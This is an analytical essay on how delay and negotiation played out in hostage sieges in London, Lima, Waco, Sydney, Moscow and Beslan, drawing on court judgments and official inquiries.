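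Karkouti gives a more personal background to the murder. Lavasani supported Iran's revolution and had quarrelled with the gunmen for days, opening his shirt and daring them to shoot him. He fell into a rage when Salim's deputy wrote a slogan on the wall insulting Ayatollah Khomeini. Karkouti thought the gunmen were writing slogans because they were getting ready to leave. The deadline explains why the gunmen killed somebody that afternoon, and the quarrels help explain why they chose Lavasani.

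The killing seems to have happened because the talks were getting nowhere. The police had stretched a handful of small concessions over six days, and the government was unwilling to give any more. When Salim made his demand at one o'clock, he asked for an ambassador. He did not ask the police to withdraw or to stop whatever they were doing next door. Suspicion of a rescue may still have shortened his patience, as he had spent the morning worrying about the wall.

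At 15:50 the home secretary ordered the SAS to prepare an assault. Its director had warned him that up to 40 per cent of the hostages might die. That evening, while an imam was trying to reason with Salim by telephone, the police heard three more shots, and the gunmen soon pushed Lavasani's body out of the front door. A pathologist estimated he had been dead at least an hour, so the police concluded that the later shots had killed a second hostage. They were wrong, but nobody outside could have known that, and at 19:07 the police handed control to the army.

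The order to attack came sixteen minutes later. Meanwhile, the negotiators offered Salim concessions to keep him on the line and stop him from shooting anyone else. They had refused his main demands for six days but now sounded ready to meet some of them, presumably without intending to. As at Mogadishu, the pretence only had to last until the soldiers were in position.

The London rescue nearly failed when a soldier coming down from the roof got tangled in his rope and another, trying to help him, put his foot through a window. Salim heard the glass break while he was talking to the negotiator. An SAS man quoted in Prospect's *Hanging by a thread* says that Salim told the negotiator he could hear suspicious noises, and that the commander then ordered the soldiers in at once, without waiting for the planned simultaneous attack. Salim put down the telephone and went to look. Lock tackled him,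 and a soldier shot Salim.

The call had kept the leader in one place until the last minute. He could still hear, but his remark immediately warned the police that the surprise was failing.

The raid lasted 17 minutes. When it began, gunmen guarding the male hostages opened fire on them, killing one and wounding two. The SAS killed five of the six gunmen and freed 19 of the 20 hostages who were alive when the raid began, a far better result than the director had estimated.

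### A tunnel in Lima

The second siege began on 17 December 1996, at a reception in the residence of Japan's ambassador to Peru. Led by Néstor Cerpa, fourteen members of the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement (MRTA), a left-wing guerrilla group, blew a hole in the wall from the house next door and took hundreds of guests hostage. They wanted the government to release jailed MRTA members and take them, together with the hostage-takers, to the jungle in central Peru. They also demanded changes to economic policy and a "war tax". By the end of January they had released all but 72 of the hostages.

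President Alberto Fujimori chose Domingo Palermo, his education minister, to negotiate. The Red Cross made contact with the rebels within hours and offered to act as an intermediary. Palermo then headed a Commission of Guarantors, which included foreign representatives and was supposed to find a peaceful solution. At the same time, Fujimori had the army and the intelligence service prepare a rescue in case the talks failed. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Cruz Sánchez et al. v. Peru* (2015) recounts both efforts and is the source for the dates below, except for the overall length of the siege.

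| When | The talks | The rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 17–20 December 1996 | Fujimori appoints Palermo, and the Red Cross reaches the rebels. | Commandos start training on the 20th. |
| January 1997 | The rebels finish releasing most of the hostages. | The army writes its plan. |
| Early March | Fujimori visits Cuba and other countries to find a place that will take the rebels. | |
| 6 March | Cerpa suspends the talks. | Cerpa announces that the security forces are digging a tunnel under the residence. |
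| 12 March | The two sides meet again. | |
| 21 March | The guarantors warn that they have nearly reached their limit. | |
| April | Fujimori offers to free three prisoners, then three more. The MRTA's leaders refuse. | |
| 22 April | | Commandos attack at 15:23. |

The army had far more time than the forces at Entebbe or in London, and it prepared on a larger scale. About 142 commandos practised first on a wooden model and then on a full replica of the residence, which the army built on a base in another part of the city. Intelligence officers rented the houses around the real residence, and miners dug the tunnels. Other officers tapped telephones and smuggled microphones into the building, and two of the hostages, a navy vice-admiral and an army lieutenant colonel, used hidden equipment to send messages out. The operation is now known as Chavín de Huántar, after an ancient Peruvian site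 with underground stone galleries.

Digging on that scale was hard to hide, and Cerpa presumably found out because his people could hear it. He announced it publicly and broke off the talks, but resumed them six days later. Later he rejected the offer of asylum in Cuba, repeated his original demands, again accused the government of planning to attack through a tunnel, and suspended the talks a second time. In April the president was still making offers. The commandos attacked 47 days after Cerpa's first announcement and 126 days after the siege began.

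As precautions, the rebels had brought gas masks, mines for sealing doors and improvised traps for the windows. After the raid, a military judge could not inspect the whole building because the rebels had mined parts of it. The hostages were upstairs on the day of the raid, away from any tunnel, but captors might keep hostages upstairs anyway because they are easier to guard there.

Despite these measures, the rebels' habit of playing a game together (foosball, in the judgment's English version) in the ground-floor living room left them exposed. The assault could begin only when at least seven or eight of them, including half of those in command, were playing there with no hostages around them, and a door on the upper floor was easy to open. On the afternoon of 22 April, the hostages with the hidden equipment reported that one rebel was guarding the captives upstairs, one was at the main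 door, and the rest were playing. The commandos set off explosions underneath the building and about 80 of them went in.

The rebels had twice said there was a tunnel, and they were right, but they seem not to have discovered that their hostages were telling the army when to use it. Fourteen people also could not have stayed alert for four months. By the time of the attack they had lived with the suspected danger for over six weeks, and each quiet day may have made it seem less urgent, though this is a guess because nobody recorded their thoughts.

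The fighting took 16 minutes. One hostage, the judge Carlos Giusti, died, as did two commandos and all fourteen rebels.

### Killings after surrender

The army reported that all the rebels had died in combat. Hidetaka Ogura, the Japanese embassy's first secretary and one of the hostages, questioned this in press interviews in December 2000 and in a letter to Peru's courts the following year. The doubts concerned the rebels Eduardo Cruz Sánchez, Herma Luz Meléndez and Víctor Peceros. If soldiers had shot them after taking them prisoner, it was murder, whatever the rebels had done before.

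The written plan had not called for this. The commandos were to "capture or eliminate" the rebels while respecting human rights, and wounded rebels were to be treated and evacuated.

In 2015 the Inter-American Court held Peru responsible for the execution of Cruz Sánchez. CEJIL, a human rights group that represented the victims' side, says in its statement *Inter-American Court Declares Peru Responsible for an Extrajudicial Execution* (2015) that he had already surrendered and was therefore protected by international law. The court considered the other two deaths separately because they happened at a different time and place in the operation. CEJIL's record of the case, *Cruz Sánchez y otros (Chavín de Huántar)*, lists the right to life among both the rights Peru violated and those it did not, which is consistent with a judgment against the state over one death but not the other two. According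 to Correa (2015), in *Inter-American Court’s Dangerous Precedent in Limiting Insurgents’ Right to Reparations*, the court also held Peru responsible for delay in investigating all three deaths.

The ruling does not cast doubt on the raid as a whole. Loyola Law School's *Cruz Sánchez et al. v. Peru*, a summary of the case, describes most of the rebels as lawful targets. According to Peru Reports' *IACHR*, Peru's own courts tried and acquitted Nicolás Hermoza, the army's commander, and Roberto Huamán, an intelligence officer who had helped arrange the tunnels and the replica. Jesús Zamudio, a colonel who had also worked on the tunnels, was a fugitive.

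London had a similar dispute. Several hostages said they had persuaded two of the gunmen to surrender before soldiers shot them, and television footage appeared to show the gunmen throwing out weapons and holding a white flag. The soldiers told the inquest they had believed the men were reaching for weapons. The jury found the killings justified.

These cases matter for negotiation as well as justice, because a surrounded man who expects the soldiers to shoot him after he surrenders has less reason to surrender, however long they wait. No evidence shows that the captors in either siege expected this, but later hostage-takers could read about both.

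### Why they kept talking

The captors believed a rescue was coming, but they did not respond by killing their hostages or refusing to talk any longer. Like any surrounded hostage-takers, they would have lost their only protection by killing the hostages.

For five days the London gunmen threatened and complained, and the SAS stayed outside. About two hours after the gunmen shot Lavasani, the government ordered the soldiers to prepare to go in, and the assault began less than six hours after the shooting. The killing led ministers to authorise it, and until then Vernon had been hoping for a surrender. The British might have attacked eventually anyway, since they had ruled out safe passage.

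Refusing to talk would have been safer for the captors than killing anyone, but it would not have helped them much either. They would still have been surrounded by armed men, and they would have lost their only way of getting out alive with some concession. Cerpa's suspension of the talks was therefore a mild threat. He could punish the government for digging by staying silent for a few days, but he could not leave, and his comrades would stay in prison until he talked again.

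Both groups apparently wanted to live. Before the London gunmen went to the embassy, they arranged to have their belongings sent to Iraq. Cerpa's main demand included a journey to the jungle for himself and his group. Even a small chance of a deal was therefore worth having, and the authorities kept that chance alive. The London gunmen got two broadcasts, although they disliked the first. Cerpa's group received an offer of asylum and then an offer to release three prisoners, later raised to six. This was well short of what Cerpa wanted, but he could reasonably have taken the increase as a sign that the government might concede more.

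The preparations also did not prove that the talks were a sham. Any competent government facing a siege prepares a rescue in case it needs one, and Fujimori's orders were of this kind. Cerpa could infer from the tunnel that soldiers were able to attack him, but not whether they would do so the next morning, in a month, or only if he started killing people. Without knowing the government's intentions, he could not be sure that waiting was a mistake.

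So the captors chose responses that fell between trusting the authorities and carrying out their own threats. They protested, moved hostages, laid mines, and made the authorities wait. Cerpa may even have thought that announcing the tunnel would make it useless, since an attack through it could no longer be a complete surprise. These responses let both groups act on their suspicions without giving up their hostages or their hopes, but they failed because they did nothing to stop the rescue preparations.

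Much of this explanation is inference, because none of the Lima rebels survived and the only surviving London captor, Fowzi Nejad, neither led the group nor conducted the talks. Hostages, police officers and soldiers have documented the captors' actions fairly well, but not their reasons, and these witnesses had reputations or legal positions to protect. Cerpa's public statements are a poor guide to what he believed, because he had good reason to accuse the government of treachery whether or not he expected an attack.

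For the same reason, nobody can say how close either siege came to a peaceful end. Vernon and Karkouti both thought that Salim was near surrender, but a man who sounds ready to give up on the telephone can change his mind the next day. In Lima, it is uncertain whether Fujimori would have honoured a deal if Cerpa had accepted asylum in Cuba, or whether Cerpa would have settled for the release of more than six prisoners but fewer than all of them. Fujimori did travel abroad to look for a refuge, which suggests that he was not merely pretending to negotiate, but he had also had commandos training since the fourth day of the siege.

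## Delay that did not help the police at Waco and in Sydney

The soldiers in London and Lima used the talks to find a way into the building. Outside Waco, Texas, in 1993, the FBI talked for 51 days and then resorted to a method it had considered in the first week. In Sydney in 2014, the police waited for most of a day and a night with a rescue plan that no commander had approved. Both forces had defensible reasons for patience, mostly ones police had been teaching since 1973. But at Waco the man inside was stalling too, and he could keep it up more easily than the FBI could. In Sydney, nobody checked whether waiting was achieving anything.

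### The first six days at Waco

On 28 February 1993 agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) went to a large, flimsy building outside Waco to search it and arrest David Koresh, the leader of the Branch Davidians, a religious group. Four agents and an unknown number of Davidians died in the gun battle that followed. The FBI took over the next day. Its director described the plan to President Clinton as a waiting strategy, in which agents would negotiate, watch and contain, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas*, published that October.

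The roughly one hundred people inside were not ordinary hostages. The FBI's tactical team thought of the children as hostages, but in a video the Davidians sent out on 9 March, about 29 people said they were staying by choice. Hunger was also unlikely to wear anyone down soon, since the group had its own well and perhaps a year's supply of food.

Even so, the talks began well. Koresh promised to send children out in pairs if a radio station broadcast his message, and he did. In *Evaluation of the Handling of the Branch Davidian Stand-off in Waco, Texas*, a separate review for the Justice Department, Dennis (1993) counts 21 children and two elderly women who had left by 5 March. That day Koresh told the negotiators that they were now dealing with his own children, who were different, and no more children left before the siege ended.

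### Koresh's promises

Koresh gave the FBI a series of conditions and dates. Several involved the Seven Seals, which close a scroll about the end of the world in the Book of Revelation. Koresh said only he could explain the seals.

| Date | What Koresh was waiting for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | A radio broadcast of his message | Children started to come out in pairs. |
| 1–2 March | A national broadcast of an hour-long tape, after which everyone would leave | Stations played the tape. Koresh said that God had told him to wait. |
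| 7 March | A negotiator who could show him the third seal, in return for some children | He told the negotiator that he had failed. |
| 19 March | A new moon, and more time | Ten adults left by 23 March, then nobody. |
| 2 April | The end of Passover | Passover ended on 13 April and everyone stayed. |
| 14 April | The completion of his manuscript on the seals, in about 14 days | The FBI used tear gas on 19 April. |

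On 2 March the FBI believed Koresh would surrender. It had him record a promise to do so at the start of the tape, sent in a stretcher because he was wounded, and had vehicles waiting for everybody else. The broadcast began at 1:30 in the afternoon. People inside said they were exchanging goodbyes, then Koresh led a prayer, then his deputy, Steve Schneider, read the Bible to the negotiators. Shortly before six, Schneider said God had now told Koresh to wait. Somebody who left the building later said that Koresh had never planned to surrender that day, and that his party had meant to blow themselves up once they were outside. If that is true, the postponement probably saved lives.

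Koresh also used up time by preaching. On 4 March he was on the telephone for more than seven and a half hours. When the FBI let his lawyer, Richard DeGuerin, into the building at the end of March, DeGuerin found that each time he settled one issue, Koresh raised another. Once, when Koresh seemed about to commit himself, he appeared to pass out, then recovered and changed the subject. Jeffrey Jamar, the FBI commander at the scene, concluded from later monitoring of conversations inside that Koresh had used the lawyers to buy time. Bruce Perry, a psychiatrist who had interviewed the released children, thought Koresh was stalling for a final battle.

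Koresh may really have been waiting for God. The negotiators could not tell, and their problem was the same either way. Police expect a surrounded man to find surrender more attractive as the days pass, but Koresh expected a murder charge and said that his life would be over once he was in the FBI's hands. Inside, he still had followers who believed he was Christ. He lost nothing by giving a new date, and when it passed the FBI could only accept another one or do something it had been hoping to avoid.

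### Pressure at the wrong moment

Jamar wanted to talk people out while making life inside unpleasant. Timing was part of the trouble. On 12 March two adults left, and Schneider promised three more would follow the next day. That night Jamar cut the electricity against the negotiators' advice, and the three stayed inside. He said he wanted the Davidians to be as cold and wet as his own men, and to show them that Koresh was not in control.

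Seven adults left on 21 March, the most on any one day. The FBI responded by clearing away vehicles and playing loud music, including Tibetan chants, through the night. Schneider passed on Koresh's reply: "Because of the loud music, nobody is coming out."

The negotiators complained that the FBI was punishing Koresh for letting people go. He learned from these exchanges to expect a penalty rather than to trust the FBI to keep its bargains. The negotiators and the tactical team also worked badly together. When the team spotted a heavy rifle in a window, the negotiators told the Davidians to move it, thinking this would make everyone safer. This dismayed the team, which no longer knew where the rifle was pointing.

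From 25 to 28 March the FBI set its own deadlines, which Fuselier had advised negotiators never to do. Each day it demanded that ten or twenty people come out by a certain hour. Nobody did, and each time armoured vehicles hauled away motorcycles, cars, fences or trees. Schneider said the damage did not matter to him because he was going "beyond this world".

The evidence that the pressure kept people inside is weaker than the negotiators' complaint suggests. Ten of the twelve adults who left after the first week did so after the electricity was cut for good. They included all three whom Schneider had promised would come out on 13 March, so the power cut seems to have delayed them by about a week. Nobody left after 23 March, but by then the people most willing to leave may already have gone. Schneider claimed that twenty more would have come out if the FBI had behaved better, but he had an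 interest in blaming the FBI. The negotiators also disagreed among themselves, and at least one approved of the punishments, according to *The Siege of the Branch Davidians at Mount Carmel Center*, a study that draws on the FBI's logs.

### The decision to use gas

On 22 March the negotiators gave Jamar a memorandum that supported both sides of the later argument. They reported that 34 people had left in 23 days and that they saw no clear sign that a large group would soon follow. They expected Koresh to stall for as long as he could. Still, they thought the long-term prospect of a peaceful ending was good, because the Davidians had set no deadlines, had used no further violence and were sounding less defiant. They recommended increasing the stress inside the building step by step, with tear gas as the last step.

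Waiting became harder for the FBI over the following weeks. Two men slipped through the perimeter and joined the Davidians. The tactical team had only 50 members, and military officers advised that it had been on full alert for too long and would have to leave soon. On 12 April, officials took a gas plan to Janet Reno, the attorney general. She asked for a military opinion and for evidence on how the gas affected children and pregnant women, and she asked whether the FBI could cut off the water instead. She approved the plan on 17 April. It called for putting gas into one part of the building at a time and giving people 48 hours to come out.

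During the first week, FBI headquarters had helped draw up an emergency plan in case killing began inside. Like the April plan, it involved armoured vehicles making holes in the walls and pumping in gas. The April plan was slower and more carefully considered, but after seven weeks the FBI had not found a different way to get people out.

The vehicles began at about six in the morning on 19 April, and the Davidians shot at them. Around noon, fires broke out in three parts of the building. Independent arson investigators concluded that people inside had started them on purpose. Nine people survived. Searchers found the remains of 75 others, including Koresh, who had a gunshot wound in the forehead. Three young children had also died of gunshot wounds, and a three-year-old boy of a stab wound.

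### Would more waiting have helped?

Gary Noesner, who coordinated the negotiators until 25 March, thought the FBI had abandoned a method that was working. He told an investigator that August that his team had been making progress until it "had the rug pulled out", according to CBS News' *FBI Gave Up On Waco*. All 35 people who left during the siege left while he was coordinator, although those were also the easiest weeks.

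Alan Stone, a physician who wrote a dissenting report, agreed with much of this. In the text PBS reproduces, he says the FBI's commanders gave too little weight to their own negotiators and behavioural experts. He also questions the decision to use gas in a closed space with 25 children inside.

Dennis accepted that the pressure may have damaged the negotiators' credibility, particularly when it came straight after people had left. But he blamed the deaths on Koresh's determination to die in a confrontation that would fulfil his prophecy, and he judged an indefinite siege unrealistic. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that after the fire none of the negotiators thought the 12 March power cut had affected the outcome, though some believed more people would have left without the pressure tactics. Those two opinions are compatible, since Koresh might have ended the siege in the same way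 with fewer people around him, and fewer than 75 might have died.

A later inquiry does not settle the question, because Danforth looked for bad acts by government agents and deliberately did not consider whether they had shown bad judgment (*Interim Report to the Deputy Attorney General Concerning the 1993 Confrontation*, 2000).

Dennis argues convincingly against an indefinite siege, but officials could have waited until about 28 April, when Koresh's latest estimate would have run out, instead of using gas on 19 April. He had let earlier dates pass, so they could reasonably expect another excuse, and the tactical team was tired. But nine more days would have tested his promise without sending vehicles into the walls.

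The early patience is much easier to defend. Two senior FBI officials considered and rejected a direct assault because they expected a great many deaths on both sides. The Davidians were heavily armed, had a clear view of anyone approaching and could shoot through the thin walls, and after the ATF raid the FBI could no longer surprise them. Waiting also got 35 people out in just over three weeks, but none of Koresh's followers came out in the four weeks after that.

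### Seventeen hours in Sydney

On the morning of 15 December 2014, Man Haron Monis took the staff and customers of the Lindt Café in central Sydney hostage. He had a shotgun and claimed to have a bomb in his backpack. He was on bail, facing charges that included sexual offences.

The New South Wales police followed their usual policy of "contain and negotiate". The coroner, Michael Barnes, thought this was the right way to begin, even after the police had classed the siege as terrorism. But in *Inquest into the deaths arising from the Lindt Café siege* (2017), he criticised them for never properly assessing whether it was working. He found that the negotiators made no progress towards a settlement at any stage, and that they did not realise this because they had no procedure for measuring progress. Police policy did not even require them to record Monis's demands, and their commanders did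 not press them about the lack of progress.

Monis wanted to debate the prime minister on air, speak live on national radio and receive an Islamic State flag. Barnes agreed that the police should refuse all three, but he thought they should have explained the refusals and looked for something smaller to offer, such as letting a released hostage read out a statement from Monis. When Monis demanded that officers and parked vehicles leave one of the streets beside the café, the police moved them and got nothing in return.

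Monis also wanted the lights turned off in Martin Place, the square outside. The police could easily have done this and asked for a hostage in exchange. Nobody pursued it until after midnight, and by then he was angrier. Unlike the London police, who had stretched out their small concessions, the Sydney police let this request become a grievance.

The police also missed eight calls from hostages to a number that was supposed to reach a negotiator, four at around 8 p.m. and four between 12:30 and 1 a.m. During the later calls, the negotiators were probably all in a shift handover meeting.

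The delay did give hostages a chance to get away, which is one of Fuselier's reasons for waiting. Five escaped during the afternoon and told the police what they had seen. But they got out on their own, so their escape was little indication of how the talks were going.

### A plan that nobody approved

The police had two ways of going in. They would launch an emergency action if Monis killed or seriously injured a hostage, or was about to. A deliberate action was a planned entry at a time the police chose. The tactical team wrote a plan for a deliberate action later than it should have, and successive commanders declined to approve it.

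Busselton Mail's *Six questions Lindt siege inquest must answer* reports that the commander nearest the café told the inquest several times, "Time is my friend in these situations." Another commander called a planned entry the last resort. Both were repeating what their force had taught them. The New South Wales police had adopted containment and negotiation after severe criticism of officers who rushed into dangerous situations, and Barnes suspected that the force had become too attached to this approach.

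Lower-ranking officers wanted the plan approved, and army specialists judged it feasible. Senior tactical officers and a team of British police experts testified that it carried less risk than an emergency entry because the police could surprise Monis. One of the British experts said that police should go in when waiting is riskier than entering.

An example with invented numbers shows why this test depends on measuring progress. Suppose a planned entry would lead to two deaths on average, while waiting would end either in a surrender with no deaths or in an emergency entry with four. Waiting is then better only if the chance of a surrender is above one half. Commanders who believed the talks were progressing could reasonably think it was. If they had known there had been no progress all day, they might have judged the chance much lower.

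They had some excuse for not knowing. The negotiators and a consultant psychiatrist told them that the talks were advancing, that the café was calm and that Monis was merely "grandstanding". He had threatened violence for hours without hurting anyone. If he had a bomb, an assault might have killed every hostage and the officers who went in. Snipers had only one possible opportunity to shoot him from outside, for about ten minutes in the evening, and they could not be sure that the head they could see was his or that no hostage was beside it.

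For these reasons Barnes did not call the commanders unreasonable for refusing to launch a planned entry, but he thought they should have approved the plan. Approving it would not have committed them to using it and might have left the tactical team better prepared.

### The last half hour

At 1:43 a.m., Tori Johnson, one of the hostages, texted that Monis was becoming more agitated and wanted to release somebody. The message did not reach the commanders. At 2:03 a group of hostages ran out, and Monis fired his shotgun.

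Barnes thought the police should have gone in soon after that shot, after briefly gathering information. The rules allowed it, because an imminent threat to a hostage was enough. But the commander was so worried that Monis would set off a bomb during an assault that, in Barnes's view, he had effectively stopped applying that part of the rule. In practice the police were waiting for somebody to die. About ten minutes after the first shot, Monis made Johnson kneel and killed him.

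Officers then stormed the café and killed Monis. Fragments of police bullets also killed another hostage, Katrina Dawson, who was sheltering on the floor, and wounded three more. Barnes held Monis alone responsible for the deaths. He also said that even a perfect response might not have saved more hostages (quoted in The New Daily, 2017).

That is a fair defence of the officers. A planned entry could have killed Dawson too, but it would have let them choose a moment when Monis was not already shooting.

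## Captors who had learned from earlier sieges in Moscow and Beslan

Hostage-takers can study earlier sieges, just as the police can. The rebels in Lima had brought gas masks and mines, so they had evidently given some thought to rescues. Chechen separatists gave rescues more thought. In October 2002 they held a Moscow theatre until Russian forces filled it with gas and stormed it. Less than two years later, another group fighting for the same cause seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia. Several things they did there look like attempts to avoid what had gone wrong for the captors in Moscow, and they made delay far more dangerous for the hostages.

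### Talks and gas in Moscow

On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed people seized a Moscow theatre and took over 900 hostages. Eighteen suicide bombers sat among the hostages. The main account of the siege comes from the European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), a case brought by survivors and victims' relatives.

In some ways the talks went as police negotiators would expect. Politicians and journalists went in, and the captors accepted food and water and released some hostages. RANE's *Hostage Taking in Moscow Will Alter Russia's Foreign Policy* (2002), an analysis written during the siege, says that these included children and Muslims. The demands also shrank. The captors first demanded that Russia withdraw all its troops from Chechnya. Later they told a member of parliament that they wanted an end to air raids, artillery fire and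 "clean-up operations", and a phone call between President Putin and Aslan Maskhadov, the separatists' president. They told a journalist that they wanted troops out of any one district and a public promise from Putin to stop the fighting.

The captors also said that they were ready to die and did not expect to leave the city alive. During the siege they shot several people. The relatives' lawyers argued that three of these people had walked into the theatre from outside, and the captors took at least one of them for a government agent. On 25 October the director of the FSB, Russia's security service, promised on television to spare the captors' lives if they released the hostages.

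Early the next morning, about 56 hours into the siege, Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system. The captors' leader ordered his people to smash the windows, and some of them seem to have shot at the glass. The women sitting with the audience covered their faces with handkerchiefs and lay down on the floor, and nobody set off a bomb. Within ten minutes most people in the hall were unconscious, and the soldiers who came in shot most of the bombers where they lay.

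More than 730 hostages survived. The Moscow Times (2011) reports that 130 died, most of them from the gas. Russian experts had blamed the deaths on the hostages' poor health, but the court found it unthinkable that 125 people of different ages had died of existing illnesses at almost the same time.

The court accepted the decision to end the talks and the use of gas, but ruled that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the medical response badly. Officials had about two days to prepare. They expected blast and gunshot wounds, so they reinforced the hospitals mainly with surgeons. They also parked bulldozers near the theatre, and these got in the way of the ambulances. To preserve secrecy, they did not tell the doctors about the gas. One hospital received 213 patients in half an hour, while the hospital next to the theatre, which had at least 300 beds ready, admitted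 89.

The delay had therefore given the threatened side time to prepare a countermeasure. It worked against the captors, but keeping it secret from them also prevented the doctors from preparing to treat its effects.

The court thought that more talking might have freed a few more hostages, but it called most of the demands unrealistic, because Russia would have lost control of some of its territory after even a partial troop withdrawal. That objection is fair for the demands about troops but weaker for the telephone call or the public statement. A former hostage said that the captors had been planning to free all the foreigners at eight o'clock that morning, about three hours after the gas came in.

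### Fifty-two hours in Beslan

On 1 September 2004 at least 32 people attacked a ceremony for the first day of term at School No. 1 in Beslan. They forced more than 1,100 hostages, about 800 of them children, into a 250-square-metre gymnasium. Unless another source is named, the details below come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), which sets out the Russian investigations and the survivors' evidence.

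At about eleven, the captors sent out a note with a telephone number and the names of people they would negotiate with. The number was wrong or the telephone was switched off, and they did not send the correct one until around four. By then they were killing male hostages, and investigators said sixteen were killed that day. When an FSB negotiator got through, the man who answered said he had killed people because the authorities had been slow to call.

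The captors wanted four men to come to the school together. Two were the presidents of North Ossetia, where Beslan is, and of neighbouring Ingushetia. The other two were Aslambek Aslakhanov, an aide to Putin, and Leonid Roshal, a paediatrician. The negotiator pleaded for time to bring them. Officials offered money and safe passage instead, and the captors refused both.

On the second afternoon of the Beslan siege, the captors let in Ruslan Aushev, a former president of Ingushetia. He came out with 26 hostages (other sources say 24), all babies and their mothers. He also carried a letter to Putin from Shamil Basayev, the Chechen commander who later claimed responsibility for the attack. Basayev wanted Russia to pull its troops out of Chechnya and recognise Chechen independence.

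Shortly after one o'clock on 3 September, two explosions hit the gymnasium while emergency workers were collecting bodies from the courtyard with the captors' agreement. The cause of the explosions is still disputed. Hostages ran out through a hole in the wall, the captors shot at them, and the Russian commander ordered an assault for which his own forces were unprepared. According to a Russian expert report, no attack was planned for that hour, and two special forces groups were training outside the town. The first firefighters arrived more than two hours after the first explosion. Over 330 people died, more than 180 of them children, according to Irish Legal News' *Russians suffered article 2 violations over Beslan failings, rules Strasbourg*.

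### What the captors did differently

| The captors' step | What it worked against | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| They broke the gymnasium windows at the start. | Gas | Good for the act. The court says only that avoiding gas was "probably" a purpose. |
| They put explosives among the hostages and kept someone at the switches. | A surprise assault | Good. A video they sent out with Aushev shows it. |
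| They refused food, water and medicine from outside. | Bargaining over physical needs | Good for the refusal. The reason is disputed. |
| They demanded four named visitors, all at once. | Slow exchanges with a trained negotiator | Good. They said so in notes and telephone calls. |
| They threatened to kill fifty hostages for each captor killed, and to blow up the school if anyone stormed it. | Snipers and assault | Good for the threat. Nobody knows whether they would have carried it out. |
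| They hid weapons in the school beforehand. | Being outgunned in a long siege | Poor. Some witnesses described it, but school staff had seen nothing. |

The best evidence that the Beslan captors had learned from Moscow is that they broke the windows on arrival. They had also brought gas masks. The Moscow captors had tried to break their windows when the gas was already in the room.

At Beslan, two captors took turns standing on switches that would set off the bombs when released, so putting them to sleep would not have made the room safe. Captors had placed explosives among hostages before, but these switches may have been an improvement on Moscow, where the bombers passed out without setting off their bombs. The captors may have chosen the switches for that reason, though this is an inference. The switches did not work as intended, since the first two explosions killed both men at the switches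 and left most of the bombs intact.

The captors' refusal of supplies did more damage to the negotiators' position, because the strain of waiting now fell mostly on the hostages. Police expect a captor to get hungry and start trading, but these captors had stored food, water and ammunition in other rooms. On the first day they let the hostages drink a little. On the second day they stopped, announced that the hostages were on a "dry hunger strike" in support of the demands, and told officials that the hostages were refusing water. By the third morning children were hallucinating and having seizures.

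Tactics may not be the whole explanation. The captors told the hostages that the tap water was poisoned, and perhaps they believed it, since drugging supplies is an obvious trick. Survivors gave another reason. Officials had told the media that there were 354 hostages, perhaps to calm the public, although a doctor among the hostages had already sent out word that there were more than a thousand. The captors had a radio and a television, and they were furious, because they could see from the crowd in the gymnasium that the figure was false. According to survivors, they refused people water after the announcement and said that no more than 350 of them should be left anyway.

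They also made it hard for a bond to form with the hostages. They ordered the hostages to keep quiet and speak only Russian, and shot a father who had repeated their orders in Ossetian. Yet one captor may have come to sympathize with the hostages. Investigators concluded that the leader, Ruslan Khuchbarov, killed one of his own suicide bombers by setting off her explosive belt because she objected to how the group was treating the children. Some survivors thought an attack from outside had set it off.

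Finally, the captors made the professional negotiator nearly useless. His lack of authority, normally an advantage, was now a weakness, because they refused to discuss better conditions or surrender with him. They told Roshal that they would kill him if he came alone. The captors were discounting, which means giving little weight to offers and requests for time because the other side might be stalling. But they kept taking calls, and someone else went in and got 26 people out.

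### Did they want a deal?

Some observers think the talks never had a chance. *Beslan terror tactics lie under the microscope*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that nobody could manage 1,500 or more hostages for long, so the captors must have planned from the start to abuse and kill them for the world's attention. That estimate is probably too high, and the captors did manage more than a thousand hostages for two days. The Independent also thought the captors were ready to die, and probably determined to, but it still preferred to prolong the talks and get out as many hostages as possible.

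Adam Dolnik, a terrorism researcher, and Keith Fitzgerald, a negotiation adviser, think officials had more room to negotiate than they used. In *Negotiating Hostage Crises with the New Terrorists* (2008), they treat such captors, even those willing to die, as rational people whose reasons a negotiator can explore.

In recorded calls, the captors mention martyrdom and "meeting in heaven". These calls are weak evidence of what the group wanted two days earlier, because they date from after the assault had begun, when the captors could hardly expect anything but death. A Russian court also later invalidated the expert report that describes the recordings, on procedural grounds.

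The captors' refusal of money and safe passage is ambiguous, because it fits both a plan to die and a real aim of getting the Russian army out of Chechnya. On the first night they also turned down officials' attempt to bring journalists from an Arab television company into the talks, which is hard to explain if they wanted only publicity.

Other actions suggest that the captors hoped to get something. They corrected the telephone number when the first one failed. They let Aushev take out the babies, agreed to the removal of the bodies, and asked for Maskhadov to join the talks. Nurpashi Kulayev, the only captor taken alive, testified that Khuchbarov had offered to release 150 hostages for each of the four men who came, or 600 people in all, more than half of those in the gymnasium. Kulayev was on trial and was repeating what he had heard from others, so his figure may be unreliable. He also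 understood that fighters and some hostages might have left for Chechnya by bus if Russian troops had pulled out of its mountain districts.

Basayev also had some reason to hope. In 1995 he had led the seizure of a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk, and after its assaults failed, the government agreed to a ceasefire and let his men go home. Two weeks before Beslan, North Ossetian police warned of an attack like the one in Budyonnovsk.

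According to IWPR's *Beslan Negotiations Shrouded in Mystery*, the captors' first demand was the release of fighters arrested after a raid on Ingushetia that June, and Putin agreed to it on condition that they freed the hostages. If so, a deal was possible on the first day. But the claim comes from a single unnamed source, and the demand does not appear in Basayev's letter, at least as the court summarises it. Officials' public statements don't help settle the matter, because they told the hostages' relatives that the captors had made no demands. Roshal repeated this at a press conference on the evening of the second day, hours after Aushev had come out with the letter.

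The captors probably did want political concessions, but they were also prepared to die without them. Such captors are harder to negotiate with than those who only want to die or only want to escape. An ordinary bank robber comes to dread his outside option, which is what happens to him if he ends the talks. A captor who regards death as martyrdom can wait without his position getting worse in his own eyes.

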